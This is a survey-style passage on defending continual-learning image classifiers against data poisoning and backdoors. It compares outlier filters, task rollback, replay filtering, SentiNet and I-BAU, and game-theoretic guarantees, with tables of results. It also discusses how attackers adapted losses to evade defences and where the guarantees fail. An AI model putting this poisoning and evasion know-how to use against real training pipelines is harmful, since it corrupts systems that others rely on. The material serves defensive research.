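### Clean test images from earlier tasks

The most direct way to notice forced forgetting is to keep some clean images from each task out of training and retest the model on them after every later task. If the model's true accuracy on an old task is $a$ and the defender has $n$ images, the measured accuracy has a 95% margin of error of about

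$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}} .$$

EWC scored 63% on the first Rotated MNIST task in the PACOL experiments. At that accuracy, the margin of error is 9.5 points with 100 images and 3 points with 1,000. PACOL lowered EWC's accuracy by 5 points at a 3% poisoning rate, so the defender would need the larger set to notice. Label flipping lowered DGR's accuracy on the same task from 93% to 22%, which the defender could detect with 20 images.

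The test measures the total loss of performance, including natural forgetting, and the defender has no attack-free run to compare it with. A sudden drop in performance during one task is a good reason to inspect that task's data, but it doesn't prove an attack.

The main obstacle to keeping a test set of old images is getting permission. Many continual learners keep no old data because of privacy rules, and a test set may break those rules just as a replay store would. Storage is rarely a problem, since a thousand CIFAR images take up about 3 megabytes. A defender who is allowed to keep old images could also replay some of them to reduce forgetting, but would need separate images for testing, because a model may do well on images it trained on even while it gets worse on others.

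The validation images must also be clean, but Pawlak and colleagues note that images split from a corrupted task are corrupted too. And the developers cannot say beforehand what accuracy an unfamiliar task should reach. This is less of a problem with label flipping and PACOL, because the target task, including any images set aside for validation, is still clean when the model learns it.

A defender who can't keep old images might reconstruct substitutes from the trained model, as the BrainWash attacker does. The attack worked no better with real images than with good reconstructions, so reconstructions might also be good enough to measure damage, though this is only a conjecture.

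A clean test set won't reveal a working backdoor, because the model still classifies clean images correctly. To detect it through testing, the defender would need images with the trigger, which they don't have.

### Filtering label flipping and PACOL

A defender can also try to remove poisoned examples before training. Liu and Ditzler tested four standard outlier filters:

- The L2-norm filter removes the examples farthest from the average of their class.
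- A one-class SVM draws a boundary around most of the data and removes what lies outside.
- An isolation forest splits the data at random and removes the examples that a few splits are enough to separate.
- The local outlier factor removes examples in sparser regions than their nearest neighbours.

The experiments used two datasets. On the 0s and 1s from Rotated MNIST, the attack targeted the first task and the poison was in the fifth. On a subset of Split CIFAR-10, the poison was in the second task. In both cases 1% of the new data was poisoned, and each filter could remove between 1% and 5% of the examples. The filters here worked on the internal features of a model trained on the first task. The table shows the percentage of poisoned images removed at the 5% limit, where removing examples at random would catch about 5% of the poison.

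| Filter | Digits, label flipping | Digits, PACOL | Photographs, label flipping | Photographs, PACOL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2-norm | 96.4 | 7.9 | 57.6 | 4.5 |
| One-class SVM | 66.0 | 18.2 | 52.9 | 57.7 |
| Isolation forest | 81.7 | 6.8 | 59.4 | 2.6 |
| Local outlier factor | 29.8 | 7.6 | 16.5 | 2.9 |

On digits, the best filter removed nearly all the flipped images, but most filters barely beat chance against PACOL. On photographs, three of the four filters did worse than chance against PACOL, so they must have scored its images as slightly more typical than clean ones.

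The one-class SVM was the exception. On Split CIFAR-10, it removed 58% of PACOL's images, and 34% even when it could discard only 1% of the data. This was the best detection result, but it came on the dataset where PACOL did the least harm, lowering DGR's accuracy by about two points at a 3% poisoning rate.

The results also depend heavily on how the defender represents the images. With raw pixels, the L2-norm filter caught 98% of the flipped digits but only 10% of the flipped photographs. An isolation forest on a t-SNE map had almost the same results. A method chosen because it worked on digits could therefore miss most flipped photographs.

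Filtering also discards clean data. If 1% of the images are poisoned and the filter removes 5%, even a filter that catches every poisoned image discards four clean ones for each. Liu and Ditzler measured the share of poison removed, not the accuracy of a model trained on the remaining data, so the benefit to the victim is uncertain. They don't describe either attacker trying to adapt to the filters, and an attacker who knew which filter the victim used could probably lower these removal rates.

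### Rolling back a suspicious task

Outlier filters assume that most of the data is clean. That fails when one supplier blurs every image in a task, because a blurred image is then no longer an outlier. Pawlak and colleagues therefore judge the task as a whole. Their defence

1. saves the model before each new task;
2. trains on the task and measures how much the model's internal activations have changed;
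3. restores the saved model and skips the task if the change is too large.

They call the measurement a task vector. That term normally means a difference between parameters, and they define it that way, but their algorithm compares activations. It passes the task's images through the model before and after training and averages the activations. If $\bar a_\ell$ is the average in layer $\ell$ and there are $L$ layers, the procedure amounts to

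$$v_\ell=\lVert\bar a_\ell^{\text{after}}-\bar a_\ell^{\text{before}}\rVert_2,\qquad c_\ell=\sum_{m\le \ell}v_m,\qquad \beta=\arctan\frac{c_L-c_1}{L-1}.$$

The angle $\beta$ measures how steeply the change accumulates from layer to layer. The defender trains several times on one early task known to be clean and uses the largest angle as the threshold, $\alpha$. Any later task with $\beta>\alpha$ counts as poisoned.

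Pawlak and colleagues tested the detector on ten-class tasks from CIFAR-100, 92% of which were clean. It classified 92.3% of tasks correctly when the attacker corrupted every class (BASE) and 86.2% when the attacker corrupted half of them (BAIT). Overall accuracy is a poor measure here because a detector that never raised an alarm would score 92%. The detection rates are more useful, at 80% for BASE attacks and 60% for BAIT attacks. Together, the accuracy and detection rates imply the following results for a stream of 1,000 tasks.

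| Attack | Poisoned tasks caught | Poisoned tasks missed | Clean tasks rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| BASE | 64 | 16 | 61 |
| BAIT | 48 | 32 | 106 |

About half of the alarms for BASE and two thirds of those for BAIT would be false, and each false alarm would prevent the model from learning anything from a clean task. Someone would therefore need to inspect rejected tasks before discarding them. It is also odd that the false alarm counts differ (61 and 106), since the same threshold on the same clean tasks should give the same number.

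The attacker didn't adapt to the detector. BAIT is harder to detect because it alters fewer images, but the researchers designed it to mislead the classifier. The defence also needs a clean task near the start. In their CIFAR-10 tests, poisoning the first task did the most damage to later training, though they expect defenders to have more control over that task than any other.

### Filtering poisoned replay

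In the attack on generative replay, poisoned data first affects the generator and later the classifier, so a defender has two models to check. Kang and colleagues considered one defence for each.

For each label, Neural Cleanse searches for a single small pattern that makes the classifier give that label to every image. Kang and colleagues report that this defence easily found fixed triggers, even when their position changed. They didn't run it against their own attack, arguing that it must fail because each of their triggers works on only one image. The researchers who introduced such triggers had already tested Neural Cleanse against them, but outside continual learning.

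The other defence filters the generator's output. Kang and colleagues applied a one-class SVM to the classifier's internal features of the replayed images, and tried removing about 15%, 25% or 35% of the images. On Split MNIST, accuracy on past tasks under the attack was around 25% without filtering. Filtering helped a little, but accuracy stayed below 50%. It helped most when the share removed was close to the true share of false labels, 25%, which a real defender wouldn't know.

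Kang and colleagues suggest that the poison makes the generator's images generally worse. If so, removing the strangest quarter of the images can't improve the rest. Their procedure doesn't filter the current task's data, so the generator still learns from all the poison.

Resisting both defences was one of the attacker's three aims from the start, so this is a harder test than the one in the PACOL experiments. But the attack does eventually reduce clean accuracy, so retesting on old images would reveal it during the next task, although the poisoned task's original data are gone by then.

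### A visible pattern against a faint trigger

Umer and Polikar's defence, adversary-aware continual learning, aims to make the model classify triggered images correctly, without trying to find the poisoned examples. The trigger in their earlier attack was faint, so the defence trains the model on a random, clearly visible pattern that should overpower it.

Brightness helps the defender's patch outweigh the trigger, as a rough calculation shows. If a unit's weights average 0.1, the trigger's faint 460-pixel frame adds about 1.4 to the unit's input, while a fully bright patch on 25 black pixels adds 2.5. The defender presumably has to add the patch to test images as well as training images for it to outweigh the trigger at test time.

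Umer and Polikar tested the defence on versions of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with learners that replay stored or generated examples. The defender doesn't need to know the target task, the target class, or the trigger's shape, size or position. The abstract reports a considerable improvement in robustness but gives no figures, and it doesn't mention attackers who know about the visible pattern. Such an attacker could use a brighter trigger, at a higher risk of someone noticing it. The patches in BadNets and the latent task backdoor are already visible, so the defence has less of an advantage against them. The defence works by overpowering a trigger, so it doesn't address attacks that force forgetting without one.

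### SentiNet and I-BAU against the latent backdoor

SentiNet examines inputs after deployment. It finds the region of an image that most influenced the model's answer and pastes that region onto other images. If the model gives them all the same label, the region probably contains a trigger. This method works better on small patches than on a frame around the whole image, because a frame has no compact region to cut out.

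I-BAU repairs the model. It alternates between finding a change $\delta$ to the inputs that causes as many errors as possible and adjusting the parameters to withstand it:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{\delta}\;\sum_i L\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta),y_i\big).$$

The search keeps $\delta$ small. The hope is that it will find something close to the trigger, so that the repair removes the backdoor.

Guo and colleagues tested both defences against the latent task backdoor, with a fixed trigger in a ResNet18 trained on Split CIFAR-10 with LwF.

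| Defence | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 90% |
| SentiNet | 81% | 89.5% |
| I-BAU | 79% | 88% |

Both defences lowered clean accuracy by more than they lowered attack success. But for each defence, the attacker had added a term to the training loss designed to evade it. Adding such a term requires control of a whole task's training, so an attacker who only supplies data can't do it.

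The comparison does not include the latent backdoor without those extra terms or an ordinary backdoor in the same learner, so it is unclear whether the adaptation defeated the defences or the defences work badly on this model. SentiNet is primarily a detector, so the shares of triggered and clean inputs it flags would be more informative than a change in average success. Guo and colleagues conclude that both of their attacks evade these defences, but this experiment covers only the latent one. The blind attacker may be harder to stop because, after a repair, the altered code can plant the trigger again at the next task.

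### Poisoning as a zero-sum game

An attacker who knows the defence can often work around it, which raises the question of what any defence can guarantee. Hu and Duan study this for regularisation-based learners by treating poisoning as a game with a new round at each task. The attacker changes the data, and the learner chooses how strongly to protect its earlier knowledge. Whatever one side gains, the other loses. The learner makes its choice through a matrix $H_t$ in the update

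$$w_t=\arg\min_{w}\;\frac1{n_t}\sum_{z\in D_t}\ell(w,z)+\tfrac12\,(w-w_{t-1})^\top H_t\,(w-w_{t-1}),$$

where $w_t$ are the parameters after task $t$, and $D_t$ is the task's data, with $n_t$ examples. A large $H_t$ keeps the model close to its previous state. The game is

$$\min_{H_t}\max_{\eta_t}\;\mathcal R_t(w_t)\qquad\text{with }\;\mathbb E\lVert\eta_t\rVert^2\le M .$$

The attacker's change to the data is $\eta_t$, and $M$ limits its size in each poisoned task. The excess risk $\mathcal R_t$ is the model's expected loss on clean data from all tasks so far, minus the lowest loss that any single model could achieve on them. The attacker knows the current model and data, so it can adapt the attack to them.

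Hu and Duan call an attack that poisons $K$ of $T$ tasks frequent if $K$ grows in proportion to $T$ and infrequent if $K$ stays fixed. The attacker's budget $M$ is unbounded if it grows at least as fast as $T$ and bounded if it grows more slowly. A shifted attack changes the data in a consistent direction, while the changes in a non-shifted attack average out to zero.

| Attack | Does the excess risk go to zero as tasks accumulate? |
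|---|---|
| Frequent, shifted | No guarantee, even with a bounded budget |
| Frequent, non-shifted, unbounded | No guarantee |
| Infrequent, shifted or not, unbounded | Yes, with task-to-task verification |
| Frequent, non-shifted, bounded | Yes, and faster with robust regularisation |

### Why no penalty can guarantee success

The impossibility theorem states that, even when every task has the same distribution, there are problems in which no choice of $H_t$ can guarantee convergence against the attacks in the first two rows. Hu and Duan prove it with a single parameter whose correct value is $w^*$. Task $t$ provides one noisy observation of that value, to which the attacker adds $\eta_t$. After rescaling $H_t$, the error $e_t=w_t-w^*$ follows

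$$e_t=(1-c_t)(\eta_t+\varepsilon_t)+c_t\,e_{t-1},\qquad c_t=\frac{H_t}{1+H_t},$$

where $\varepsilon_t$ is ordinary noise. Suppose the attacker adds the same amount $\Delta$ in every task. The average error at the end is then

$$\mathbb E[e_T]=\Delta+(e_0-\Delta)\prod_{t=1}^{T}c_t .$$

If the learner protects old knowledge so strongly that the product stays above zero, part of the starting error $e_0$ remains even without an attack. If the product goes to zero, this error disappears, but the learner converges to $w^*+\Delta$.

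In the second row, the attacker adds independent noise of variance $M$ to every task. The learner's best defence is to average the noise over all $T$ tasks, which leaves an error of about $M/T$. This error does not go to zero if $M$ grows as fast as $T$.

The first argument applies beyond continual learning. Data in which every observation has moved by $\Delta$ look the same as clean data for which the correct answer is $w^*+\Delta$, so no method could tell the two apart without outside information. In the proof, the attacker poisons every task, although the theorem's definition of "frequent" includes any constant fraction. The proof therefore doesn't show how much harm an attacker can do by poisoning one task in ten. In that case, a learner that gave all tasks equal weight would have an average error of $\Delta/10$, and one that could recognise some of the poisoned tasks might do better.

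### Comparing neighbouring tasks

When attacks are infrequent, the learner can try to reject poisoned tasks. Looking for unusually large updates isn't enough, because a clean task also causes a large update when it corrects the effects of an earlier attack.

Suppose a parameter should be 0 but an undetected attack has left it at 4, and each task moves it halfway towards the value that fits that task's data best. A clean task, for which that value is 0, moves the parameter from 4 to 2. A poisoned task, for which it is 5, then moves the parameter from 2 to 3.5. The clean task caused the larger update, so a defender who looked only at update size would suspect the clean task.

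Hu and Duan's task-to-task verification combines two consecutive updates so that the model's earlier state cancels out. With one parameter, their formula reduces to

$$d_t=\left|\frac{u_t}{a_t}-\Big(\frac1{a_{t-1}}-1\Big)u_{t-1}\right|=|v_t-v_{t-1}|,$$

where $u_t$ is the update at task $t$, $v_t$ is the value that the task's data favour, and $a_t$ is the share of the distance to it that the model moves. In the example, the score is $|1.5/0.5-(-2)|=5$, the difference between the poisoned task and the clean one. Had the later task been clean, it would have moved the parameter from 2 to 1, and the score would have been zero.

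A high score doesn't identify which of the two tasks was poisoned, so the defence discards both. In the one-parameter case, two neighbouring tasks poisoned by the same amount in the same direction would score zero, so a run of such tasks would be detectable only at its ends.

The guarantee for this method assumes that

- the model is a linear regression, and all tasks share the same correct parameters $w^*$;
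- the attacker changes only the labels, not the inputs;
- clean data provide information about every parameter direction in a constant share of the tasks;
- the learner uses a particular EWC-like penalty and a threshold calculated from the noise.

With $K$ poisoned tasks, the final error then satisfies

$$\mathbb E\lVert w_T-w^*\rVert^2=O\!\left(\frac{K^2}{\epsilon\,T}\right),$$

where $\epsilon$ is the permitted probability of any false alarm. With ten poisoned tasks, a sequence of 10,000 tasks has a bound a hundred times smaller than a sequence of 100. If a tenth of the tasks are poisoned, the bound grows with $T$ and guarantees nothing.

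The threshold is also very loose for short sequences. In the one-parameter case, it equals $\sqrt{2T/\epsilon}$ times the typical noise in one task's estimate. For $T = 100$ tasks and a false-alarm probability of $\epsilon = 0.05$, that is about 63 times the noise. In theory, the learner can tolerate undetected shifts this large because later tasks eventually dilute them. Hu and Duan derive a tighter threshold for noise that rarely takes extreme values.

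Their experiments use a simpler rule that raises an alarm when the score exceeds a multiple of its recent average. They split CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10 into 100 tasks each and poisoned ten at random. They trained only the last layer of a pretrained network on CIFAR-100 and a whole network from scratch on CIFAR-10. The rule detected every attack, and on CIFAR-100 accuracy stayed close to that of an unattacked learner. The attacker knew the model, but the paper describes no attempt by the attacker to keep the score below the alarm level. The theorem covers attacks that stay below its own threshold, but not those that stay below the simpler rule's threshold.

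Tasks that really differ could be harder to handle because the theory assumes that all tasks have the same correct parameters. A task with unfamiliar classes might raise the score even if none of its data is poisoned.

### Robust regularisation

Rejecting tasks doesn't help when almost all of them are poisoned. For frequent attacks whose changes average out to zero, Hu and Duan instead choose the penalty that limits the worst damage. The attacker concentrates noise in the directions where it disturbs the model most, so the learner adjusts the penalty in those directions until no single direction dominates.

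The improvement is easiest to see in the part of the error bound that comes from the attack. For an EWC-like penalty, that part is

$$\max_j\frac{M}{T\,\tilde\gamma_j},$$

where $\tilde\gamma_j$ measures how much information a task's data provide about direction $j$. One poorly covered direction can therefore determine the whole bound. Robust regularisation replaces this maximum with a term that combines all the protected directions. Both versions shrink as $1/T$ when $M$ is fixed, so the gain is a smaller error at each stage rather than a faster rate. The proof covers label poisoning in a special stationary case where the protected directions stay the same.

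On CIFAR-100, the method reduced the damage compared with plain EWC. iCaRL, which stores and replays old examples, did better than EWC when only ten tasks were poisoned. Hu and Duan attribute this to its clean stored examples. When attacks were frequent, iCaRL did much worse than the regularisation-based methods, so replay isn't a reliable defence against every poisoning pattern.

Most published attacks that force forgetting fall outside both guarantees. Li and Ditzler's attacker poisons every later task in a chosen direction, so the poisoning is both frequent and shifted. BrainWash and single-task corruption affect only one task, but they change images rather than labels.

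### Whether the guarantees cover triggers

The excess risk in the game averages the loss over clean data. Images with the attacker's trigger are practically absent from that data, so a model could have almost no excess risk and still give the target label to every triggered image. A guarantee of low excess risk therefore protects against forced forgetting and other general damage, but not against backdoors.

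The theorems for the two defences use a stricter measure, the distance between the learned and correct parameters. In a linear model, if that distance goes to zero, the model's response to any fixed input, including one with a trigger, also becomes correct. But the theorems assume that the attacker changes only labels, so no triggered image enters training. They also assume that clean data provide information about every direction. A trigger on pixels that are black in all clean images violates this second assumption, because clean data provide no information about the weights on those pixels.
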